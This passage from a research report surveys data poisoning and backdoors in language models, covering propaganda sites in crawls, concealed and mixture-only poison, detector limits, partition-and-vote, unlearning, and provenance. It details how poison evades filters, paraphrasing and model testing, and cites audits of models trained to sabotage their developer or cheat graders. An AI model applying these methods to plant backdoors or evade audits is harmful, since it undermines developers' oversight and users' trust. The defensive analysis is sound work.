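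A later study suggests the problem persists. Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% explicitly refuted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Demos says false material on credible-looking sites, which chatbots find by searching, is also to blame. In a controlled test, Li and colleagues had models read state-media articles before answering questions about territorial disputes. The answers shifted toward the publishing country's claims.

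Some people spread bad data to protest against AI companies, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make the models useless. A website owner who joins them can serve false or garbled pages to crawlers. One Reddit group devoted to poisoning has 46,000 followers. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. This too affected a search-backed answer. In training data, garbled pages without a consistent pattern may have little effect, because large models tolerate random noise.

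### Evidence of effects on training

To see whether Pravda articles could reach training data, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site. It found 37 pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site was growing much faster, so Common Crawl had copied only part of it. A single crawl contains around two billion items, so 40,000 pages is a tiny share, but it is far more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

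DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. Its test used Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. The researchers instead gave the model the opening sentence of an older article, published by the Russian outlet RT in January 2023, and it reproduced the rest almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had stored it at least 17 times.

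The model's training data must have included that text in some form, but this doesn't establish that the model repeats the claim when a user asks an ordinary question about Ukraine. The same test failed for a site in Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab correctly concludes that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee its use in training. But the failed test does not show that the pages were left out of the training data, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it.

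DFRLab also warns that only a full and expensive retraining can remove such content. The experiments suggest that whether full retraining is needed depends on what the content taught the model. Instruction tuning removed most of the preference that Graf and colleagues planted in their larger models, but the ordinary-text trigger survived all of Hu and colleagues' clean training.

The best evidence that real web pages have changed models through training comes from research on state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated in an open dataset derived from Common Crawl. When they trained an open model further on such material, its answers became more favorable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions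 when asked in Chinese instead of English.

The additional training shows that such pages can change a model, but the researchers chose how much of the material to use. The comparison between languages concerns real products, but other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute to the results. State media is not necessarily poison in the strict sense, because its authors may be writing only for human readers. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2026) that states' efforts to shape public discussion sometimes influence language models unintentionally.

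Small languages are the most exposed to this kind of influence. Li and colleagues calculate that state media supplied 0.19% of the English pages in FineWeb's 2025 crawls, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. These figures include independent public broadcasters as well as outlets under government control. A few outlets can supply much of a model's Uyghur training text on a subject, with far fewer other pages to counter a false claim than there are in English.

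At least one developer has acted on the threat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose training data excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. The developer could exclude the network because investigators had already identified it and published its addresses. A new website with a few hundred programming tutorials would not be on any such list.

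## Can inspecting the data show that it is benign?

If a page isn't on a blocklist, a developer has to judge it by its content. Some poison is easy to spot this way. A programmer who read one of the attacker's tutorials closely would notice that the login routine accepts any password. Insecure code is worth removing whether its author was malicious or careless.

Showing that the remaining pages are benign is harder, because a page's effect depends on the rest of the corpus and an inspector usually looks at one page at a time. To show that a whole dataset is benign, the inspector would have to show that no group of its documents will teach the model something an attacker wants. For example, a thousand accurate product reviews could teach a model to favor one company if the attacker published only the favorable ones, and an inspector who checked each review would find nothing wrong.

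### Why a planted pattern can look natural

A backdoored image classifier has learned to connect a trigger, such as a small red square, with a label, such as "dog". But a clean classifier also connects patterns with labels. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) describes any such pattern as a function *φ* that equals 1 for images that contain it and 0 for all others. A function that detects red squares has the same form as one that detects cat ears, and neither shows who put the pattern in the data.

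To demonstrate this, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, without changing the labels. Each altered image was still a correctly labeled picture of a cat. When the researchers then added a hat to a picture of something else, the trained model shifted toward predicting "cat". They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the whole picture as "tennis ball".

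A detector would therefore have to flag the hats and pass the tennis balls, although both affect the model in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that the task is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the clean data or the attack. Existing defenses make such assumptions, often without stating them, and can fail when the assumptions are false.

| What the defender assumes | When the assumption fails |
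|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representations. | An attacker who knows about the defense makes the two kinds overlap. |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape. | The attacker uses a larger pattern that still looks natural, such as a hat. |
| Poisoned examples don't improve the model's accuracy on clean data. | The attacker gives the poisoned examples correct labels. |
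| Every pattern the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can poison. | Some useful patterns are rare. |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score on images with the pattern when exactly *k* such images are in the training data. The strength of the pattern is the effect of adding one more:

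*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

A successful backdoor must be strong for some value of *k*, because the trigger has no effect on the model's output when there are no poisoned images and controls it when there are enough.

They tested this on eight attacks against CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. After they removed the most suspicious images and retrained the model, it correctly classified 83% to 85% of images with the trigger, compared with as few as 11% before. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. However, estimating the strengths took 100,000 training runs for each attack, which is far too many for a large language model. The method also discards a lot of clean data. In the attacks that poisoned 1.5% of the images, the researchers removed 10%, so at least 85% of what they removed was clean.

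The argument does not rule out a detector built to identify harmful content, though such a detector works only if the harm is visible in the document. For example, a program that analyzes code might detect a login routine that accepts any password, even if the rest of the page looks natural.

### Poison that never mentions its trigger

If a model starts treating every mention of one film as praise, an engineer can search the training data for the film's title. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that this search may find none of the poisoned examples. The researchers targeted a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, using "James Bond: No Time to Die" as the trigger. They took negative sentences about the film, labeled them positive, and had a program replace words one at a time until no words from the title remained.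 The program chose each new word by estimating how it would change the trained model's response to the title.

Fifty of these sentences made the model classify 49 out of 100 negative test sentences about the film as positive. Fifty sentences that did contain the title made it misclassify all 100, so concealment roughly halved the attack's effect. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

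The concealed sentences are often broken English, so Wallace and colleagues tried to find them by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. They ranked 6,970 training sentences from highest to lowest perplexity. The first 622 included only 18 of the 50 poisoned sentences (chance would give about 4), partly because genuine reviewers also write convoluted prose. A second method ranked sentences by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the misclassified test sentences. The first 1,555 in that ranking included 42 of the 50 (chance would give about 11), but the defender must already know the trigger to use this method.

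Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, applied a similar idea to language models trained from scratch. They wanted to help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a model on their data without permission. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both random sequences of tokens, and kept them out of the training data. They then composed other texts that would change the model in nearly the same way as training on the secret. If *g*ₛ is the direction in which the secret would change the model's parameters, and *g*ₚ is the direction in which the composed texts change them, the researchers looked for texts that maximize

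cos(*g*ₛ, *g*ₚ)

which equals 1 when the two directions are the same.

In one test, these texts made up 0.003% of the training tokens. Every token of the secret response then ranked among the 20 most likely predictions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. For a model a tenth of that size, only 20% of the response's tokens ranked that high. Further training on a billion clean tokens changed neither figure, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. Ranking in the top 20 is a weaker result than producing the response outright, but it would almost never happen by chance.

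An inspector who knew the secret could have searched the whole corpus without finding it. But the composed texts are easy to spot because they are mostly gibberish. In the 2025 preprint of *Winter Soldier*, a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The preprint doesn't report how much clean text the classifier would also reject. Bouaziz and colleagues left making the texts look natural to future work.

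These two papers suggest that an attacker cannot both hide the poison's purpose and make it read naturally, but a more recent result weakens that conclusion.

### Poison that works only in a mixture

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that a suspect batch of data can create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data, even if a small model trained on the batch as a test behaved normally.

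In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used poison made up of 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael, and their answers. The answers were genuine names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that Americans no longer use. Earlier researchers had found that such answers can teach some models to write as though they lived in the nineteenth century. After training on the 600 examples alone, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took on this persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 similar requests from users with other names, answered with bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for other names stayed low. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI judge identified the persona, and the researchers found the judge lenient.

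This is probably because the poisoned examples are ambiguous by themselves. Each one contains both the name Michael and a request for a bird, so the model can link the antique style to either. It tends to link the style to the request, which is more prominent. The clean examples contain the request without the style, so the name becomes the better explanation for the style.

Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple statistical model. It predicts how much of the planted trait appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present:

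*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

*p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, but adding unrelated text leaves it at 0.03.

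An experiment of the same size gave similar results. A copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to speak only German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael. The lists contained no German, yet a model trained on them together with 100,000 ordinary lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time. A model trained without the ordinary lists never answered him in German, even after the same number of training steps. A person inspecting this poison would see only numbers. This kind of poison, unlike the bird names, works only if its author and the victim start from the same model, so it is of little use against a laboratory that trains a model from scratch.

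These results show that diluting the poison with clean data, a possible defense described in the first section, can backfire when the clean data closely resembles the poison. Unrelated data is safer. When the researchers replaced all the ordinary number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared, but when they replaced only half, some of it remained.

It is unclear whether any of this happens during initial training on web text. Clarke and colleagues found the effect in fine-tuned language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They report that extra clean data starts to weaken the backdoor once a batch, the group of examples used for each model update, contains fewer than one poisoned example on average. A few hundred poisoned pages in a web corpus would average far fewer than one per batch. The danger is more immediate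 for developers who fine-tune on small datasets from outside sources and test each dataset separately.

### What filters and rewriting remove

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned data. They planted several kinds of poison in documents that had already passed the quality filters, using 257 to 310 documents for each kind. They then had a language model paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia and checked what poison was left.

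| Planted material | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters following a trigger | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| The trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. This is expected, because a good paraphrase preserves a document's meaning, including any false claims. Losing the trigger would disable most backdoors of the third kind, although an attacker could compensate by planting more documents. At a survival rate of 6.7%, about 3,700 documents would leave 250 with the trigger intact. A trigger that carries meaning, such as the name of a programming project, might survive more often, since a faithful paraphrase of a tutorial about the project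 has to name it.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) reports an attack that still works after a different model has paraphrased every training example, and concludes that defenses applied only to the data are insufficient. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) shows that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### How good would a detector have to be?

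Suppose a corpus contains 10 billion documents, and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that installed a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. A detector catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean text. It flags

250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

10,000,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000,000 clean documents

Only about one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned. At one minute each, reading all the flagged documents would take one person about 80 years of full-time work, so the detector is nearly useless for finding out who attacked and how.

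The detector is still useful for protecting the model, because the developer can drop everything it flags without reading any of it. This removes only 0.1% of the corpus, whereas the ordinary filters in Graf and colleagues' test rejected more than nine-tenths of the pages with comments. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, and in Souly and colleagues' experiment even 100 were too few to poison the model. False alarms would be a serious problem only if they were concentrated in a small language or a narrow subject, where the detector might remove much of the available text.

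The weak point of inspection is the detector's catch rate. If the detector catches a fraction *r* of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through must plant 250/(1 − *r*). That comes to 25,000 documents at a catch rate of 99%, 500 at 50%, and only 278 at 10%.

Developers can measure the catch rate only on attacks they know about. An attacker who has access to the detector, or to a similar one, can keep revising the poison until it passes. Such revision made little difference for Graf and colleagues' comments, but the filters in that test were not designed to detect poison, so the result is weak evidence about a dedicated detector. One attacker's documents are also likely to resemble one another, so a detector that catches 99% of poison on average might miss nearly all the documents from a new attack.

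### Testing the finished model

Testing the trained model can reveal harm that arises only from the combination of documents, even if the tester doesn't know which documents caused it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (Alignment Science Blog, 2026) checked whether Anthropic's audit of new models would expose one that had learned to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three such models and did not flag either of two benign ones. However, the researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to conceal their behavior, so the result doesn't show that the audit would find a backdoor.

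Another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments shows how a backdoor can escape such a test. They trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of honest conversations with an ordinary instruction and poisoned ones in which the assistant is told that its only goal is to pass the grading, and cheats to satisfy a grading program. When a fifth of the conversations were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under the grading instruction, compared with 4.3% before this training. Under the ordinary instruction the rate was 4.5%, so a tester who used only that instruction would have seen almost no change.

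A tester may not need the exact trigger. An instruction that resembled the one about grading, but did not describe cheating, produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time. But the model trained on number lists never answered in German when the researchers used a name other than Michael.

A tester can't feasibly try every possible trigger, because three words chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion different sequences. The search is much smaller if the trigger is an ordinary name. A tester could ask a coding assistant for a login routine for each of a million software projects, run the results, and have a reasonable chance of finding the backdoor from the poisoned tutorials. But the tester would first have to guess that the trigger is a project's name and that the harm is in the login code.

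Even a tester who guesses the rare string may have to try it many times before seeing the malicious command. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the string produced the command on 1.8% of tries. At that rate, a tester would need about 165 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

Testing has a stricter limit when the attacker trains the model. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a malicious trainer can add a backdoor that leaves the model looking exactly like an honestly trained one. Verifying that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm doesn't rule this out, because the trainer can manipulate the algorithm's random choices. This result applies to a company that gets a finished model from a trainer it has no reason to trust. It doesn't imply that poison from the web is undetectable, because someone who writes a web page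 can't control training's random choices.

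## What else can limit poison from authentic sources?

A developer who cannot tell which documents are poisoned can still limit how much any one source affects the model. The developer can require agreement among independent sites, test how each source changes the model, or train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. If poison gets through, provenance can help the developer remove it. None of these measures proves that a document is benign. Most of them depend on knowing which documents share a source, so certificates, signatures and provenance records are more useful here than for judging content.

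### Agreement among sites

Under an agreement rule, the developer extracts claims from the crawled pages and drops any claim that too few independent sites make. Carlini and colleagues suggested such a rule for pairs of images and captions but did not test it. They compared the problem to that of blockchain participants, who must agree on a record even though some of them may be dishonest.

Suppose the rule requires three sites, and each site has a 1% chance of carrying a particular false claim. If the sites are independent, the chance that three given sites all carry it is 0.01³, or one in a million. If one person owns all three, the chance is 1%, the same as if the rule required only one site.

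A certificate proves that a page came from a particular domain, so an attacker can't fake the agreement of a well-known newspaper. But it doesn't show whether two domains have the same owner. If a developer simply counted domains, the sites of the Pravda network would count as confirming one another's claims. A developer could treat sites with similar text or shared servers as one source, but an attacker can reword the text with a language model and rent servers from different companies. Honest sites also copy one another, so ten reports of an event may all come from one news agency.

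An attacker may not need to own any of the sites. One person could write comments on a hundred blogs, all with honest hosts. The rule depends on the authors being independent, but a certificate identifies only the site.

Requiring sources to agree also removes true information. The only instructions for an obscure program may be on its maker's website, and a local newspaper may be the only one to report a council's decision. The loss would be worst in small languages such as Uyghur, where several state media outlets could confirm one another but a lone independent page would have no other source to confirm it. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoning in the stored memory of AI agents, points out that a defense's attack success rate does not reveal this kind of damage. A rule that rejected every page would stop every attack but also discard all the true information.

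Some poison contains nothing false. The antique bird names that Clarke and colleagues used as poison were genuine, and anyone could confirm them in many old books.

Agreement is easier to apply when a chatbot answers from search results, because the question is known and there are only a few pages to compare. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes an earlier defense of this kind. The model writes a separate answer from each page, then writes a final answer using the keywords that recur. A single poisoned page can influence only one of the separate answers. This protects against poisoned search results, but not against a backdoor the model learned in training.

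A theoretical result also supports combining agreement with provenance. *Utility Under Attack* describes another team's computer-checked proof about agents' stored memories. According to the proof, no defense that looks only at a memory's content or its chain of sources is reliable if an attacker can launder poison, or pass it along so that its true origin is lost. The system must record the origin when the memory is written. It is then enough to make that record impossible to alter and to require corroboration before giving a memory more authority. An agent's operator can record the origin at that point because the operator's own software writes the memories, but a web crawler's operator can't, because the crawler collects pages that other people have already written.

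### Testing the effect of each source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use provenance to look for poison before a model goes into use. Their reasoning is that an attacker usually controls only some of the sources, so poisoned examples will be concentrated in a few groups. The method needs a small set of examples that the developer already trusts:

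1. Group the untrusted data by a feature of its provenance, such as the device or user account that supplied it.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted examples.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard that group.
5. Repeat for each remaining group.

This method depends on reliable provenance because it must group data by something the attacker can't easily falsify. For example, a person who reports false credit card transactions can lie about the details but can't choose which account the transactions are posted to.

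Provenance matters even more in a second version of the method, for developers who have no trusted examples. The developer uses half of each group for training and the other half for evaluation, and leaves a group out of the evaluation while judging it, because the group's own poisoned examples would otherwise count in its favor. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the poison from the training half alone made accuracy appear to fall from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation half still contained examples with the attacker's false labels. When they removed the source from both halves, accuracy rose to 93%, and the method correctly flagged the source.

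They tested the version with trusted examples on simulated networks of data-collecting devices. In one experiment, poisoning 200 of 1,000 training examples lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The method began to help with 120 trusted examples, and with 280 it did almost as well as removing all the poison. In a test with 100 examples from each device, it stopped helping when half or more of the devices were compromised.

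The method can also discard good data. In a test with 50 examples per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, accuracy was 85.8% with no defense and 83.4% with the method. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly discarding a large group can do a lot of harm, so developers need to choose group sizes carefully.

These attacks were meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor usually leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, so removing its source would not improve accuracy. Removing the attacker's programming tutorials might lower it slightly, since most of the code in them is sound. Baracaldo and colleagues note that the comparison could use a measure other than accuracy, but that measure would have to include the trigger to catch a backdoor.

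Several sources working together can also defeat the test, a case that Baracaldo and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose an attacker puts 250 poisoned documents on each of two sites, and 250 are enough to install the backdoor. Removing either site leaves the backdoor in place, so neither appears responsible.

The method is also hard to scale because it requires at least one training run for each source. That is practical for a dozen devices and a simple classifier, but a corpus drawn from a million websites would need at least a million runs. Developers could run the tests on small models, but these may not show the problem, since Hu and colleagues' smallest agent rarely produced the malicious command.

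### Partition and vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) developed a defense with a mathematical guarantee. The developer sorts the training examples into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example's contents decides which part it goes into, so adding a new example doesn't move any of the others. Each poisoned example can therefore change at most one model's vote.

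Suppose there are 101 parts, and the models vote 70 to 31 for the correct answer. In the worst case, each corrupted model switches from the correct answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 39 votes by two. After 19 such switches the vote is 51 to 50, and the correct answer still wins. After 20 it is 50 to 51. In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the answer is safe from

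*ρ* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋

added or removed examples, where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like and does not require a clean original, so it can be used against poison written before the crawl. If a developer's existing dataset produces a vote of 70 to 31 and contains at most 19 poisoned examples, removing them all would not change the answer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

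Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of training images an attacker could add or remove with half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
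| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method works well for digits, which a model can begin to recognize from about 20 examples, but photographs are harder. Splitting the data into more parts means an attacker has more votes to overturn, but each model has less data and makes more mistakes, so the winning margin may shrink. A better voting scheme might not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to make an accurate prediction, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If so, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the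 best possible defense, as long as it uses the most data-efficient learner.

### Sorting by document or by owner

A guarantee against 19 poisoned documents is of little use when an attacker can easily publish 250. If a hash spreads those 250 documents at random over 101 parts, the expected number of parts that receive at least one is

101 × (1 − (100/101)²⁵⁰) ≈ 93

which is far more than 19. But suppose the developer sorts documents by owner instead, so that everything from one owner goes into the same part. One owner's 250 documents, or 250,000, then reach only one part and can change only one vote. To overturn the vote of 70 to 31, the attacker needs 20 owners in 20 different parts, all of which would otherwise have voted for the correct answer. An attacker who couldn't choose the parts would need about 34 owners on average, because some would share a part or land in one that already voted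 for the runner-up.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, tested the same idea in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. They observe that a guarantee based on the number of poisoned examples fails when one malicious device can supply as many as it likes. One version of their method therefore assigns each user to a group by hashing their ID. With 1,000 users, 100 of them malicious, divided into 500 groups, the vote among the groups' models was certain to classify at least 81% of MNIST digits correctly whatever the attackers did.

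Their users could not change their identification numbers after registering. Websites have no such permanent identity, so anyone who buys a respected site's expired domain also gets its vote. Cao and colleagues note that an attacker can simulate many fake smartphones on one powerful computer. Registering 34 domains is even easier, so sorting by owner works only if the developer can tell when one person owns several domains.

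Random sorting may protect better in practice than its guarantee suggests, because the guarantee assumes that a single poisoned document can control a model's vote. When 250 documents are spread over 101 parts, each model gets two or three, far too few even for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. To give each model an average of 250, the attacker would need about 25,000 documents (250 × 101). With sorting by owner, 20 well-placed owners could carry out the attack with 5,000 documents, 250 from each. Which method is safer depends on whether the attacker finds it harder to produce documents or to pose as many owners.

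### Voting with language models

Training 101 models on separate parts does not have to take 101 times as much compute, because each document is still used only once. The main problem is that each model learns from so little data. Dividing FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens equally would give each model about 150 billion, not much more than the 100 billion that Hu and colleagues used for their small test models. The developer would also have to run all 101 models to answer each question. If the data is sorted by owner and only one website reports a fact, at most one model learns it, and the others outvote that model. Partition and vote therefore loses rare facts, as the agreement rule does.

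Voting on text is also harder than voting on labels, since 101 models will rarely write the same sentence. Ghitu and Wicker have the models vote on one token at a time, so every model must wait for the result before continuing. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but the votes are split among different wordings and the guarantee becomes weaker.

They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request, dividing 50,000 examples into 500 parts. For at least half of the test requests, an attacker would have had to poison 249 or more examples to produce a different valid tool call. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But on a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

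Tool calls are short and have a fixed format. For ordinary conversation, Ghitu and Wicker took a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers, split it into 20 parts, and used it to train another 1-billion-parameter model. With simple voting, they could guarantee that an answer would stay entirely unchanged for an average of 6.1 tokens against one poisoned example, and half a token against nine. A weaker guarantee, that poison could not make the model continue a particular harmful answer, covered 20.8 tokens against one example and 9.2 against nine.

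The vote helped even where no guarantee applied. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 parts, to make models bring up a chosen subject such as Tesla. In the most successful attack, a single model brought up the subject 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the group of 20. The group may have done better because each of its models trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples.

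These experiments divided only the data used for later training. All the models in a group started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor that model had learned from the web could affect every vote. To protect against poisoned web pages, a developer would have to divide the pretraining data too, which would cause the greatest loss of knowledge.

### Removing a source after discovery

When someone exposes a poisoned site, provenance records let a developer find everything that came from it, including pages that look harmless. The developer can then delete it all and retrain. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, points out that retraining from scratch without a user's data fully removes its influence but takes a lot of computing. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) needed 512 high-end graphics processors for three days to pretrain a fairly small model, with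 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. A developer who retrains a commercial assistant must also repeat the training that follows pretraining.

Retraining works only if the developer finds enough of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data, and removing 80% of the manipulated examples before retraining did not eliminate the harm. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker who plants 1,250 can lose four-fifths of them and still succeed. A provenance record can lead the developer to every poisoned page if they all come from one site, but if the attacker spreads them over ten domains with no visible connection, exposing one domain may leave enough poison on the other nine for the attack to work.

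Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain data without full retraining, but so far it has been unreliable against poison. Pawelczyk et al. (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, conclude that current methods offer "limited benefit over retraining". *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers whose owners had already identified the poisoned data, and found that some methods that undid the effects of false labels left backdoors working.

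Other results are more encouraging, especially when the developer has found only part of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed one kind of backdoor from an image classifier using only 10% of the manipulated examples. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved on that method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Unlearning can do better than retraining in these cases because retraining on the remaining poison teaches the model the backdoor again.

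A developer who knows the trigger can use a method that takes less compute. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger by showing it text in which an ordinary continuation followed the trigger. This took twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors.

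Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore a trigger for German also disabled a trigger for French. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of also disabling an attacker's unknown ones. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", usually survived the removal of other kinds. The malicious command in Hu and colleagues' experiment was also a fixed piece of text, so that backdoor might survive too.

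Developers can also design a model so that data is easier to remove. Shi and colleagues trained a separate module for each of seven collections, such as news and computer code, and combined them with a module trained on public web text. Deleting a module removes all influence of its collection without retraining. Deleting the news module made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its other abilities. In a smaller test with four collections, the combined model averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

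This system is meant for owners who might want to withdraw their data, but it would also let a developer drop a supplier whose data turned out to be poisoned. It would not help against poison in the public web text, because every other module is built around the one trained on that text. The system also sends each token to the modules that suit it best instead of having all the modules vote, so a poisoned module for computer code would handle exactly the requests the attacker wanted to reach.

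### Whether accountability deters attackers

Provenance may discourage some attackers from trying. A publisher who signs pages under a real name could lose readers, customers or a lawsuit if someone traces a backdoor to those pages. A company that sells training data has even more to lose, and a buyer can write penalties into the contract. In simple terms, the threat works if

*p* × *L* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that someone discovers the poison and traces it to its author, *L* is what the author would lose, and *B* is what the author expects to gain.

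For an anonymous website, both *p* and *L* are small. The backdoor may go unnoticed for years, and if somebody traces it, the record leads to a domain that the attacker can abandon. Blocking the domain keeps its pages out of future training data but doesn't fix models already trained on them. The attacker can also deny intent, since a careless programmer might write the same faulty login routine.

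Even a long and consistent record may not identify a person. The signatures on the xz releases identified the Jia Tan account but not the person behind it. Governments are also hard to deter, because a state that wants to influence foreign models may not mind being identified. The sites in the Pravda network are already under EU sanctions.

A developer could accept pages only from publishers who have proved their legal identity. Posing as 34 owners would become harder, and agreement rules and sorting by owner would become more reliable. But this would also exclude most personal websites and forum posts, along with writers who have good reason to stay anonymous.

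## Do official guides and industry standards keep the two guarantees apart?

Many developers will rely on published guidance to choose among these measures. Government agencies and industry groups usually distinguish integrity from trustworthiness when they discuss a particular attack. They are less careful in summaries and tables, where several present provenance or signatures as a remedy for data poisoning in general. A developer who reads only the summary could conclude that a signed dataset is safe.

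### The 2025 joint guidance

The guidance that NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 gives different advice for index datasets, snapshots such as Wikipedia's, and general web crawls.

For index datasets, the agencies recommend the hash check that Carlini and colleagues proposed. The agencies also advise curators to download the data again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed.

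For snapshots, the agencies repeat the same researchers' proposals for random ordering and a holding period, and acknowledge that both need a trusted curator who can recognize a malicious edit. They advise users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, but don't name anyone who does this for Wikipedia.

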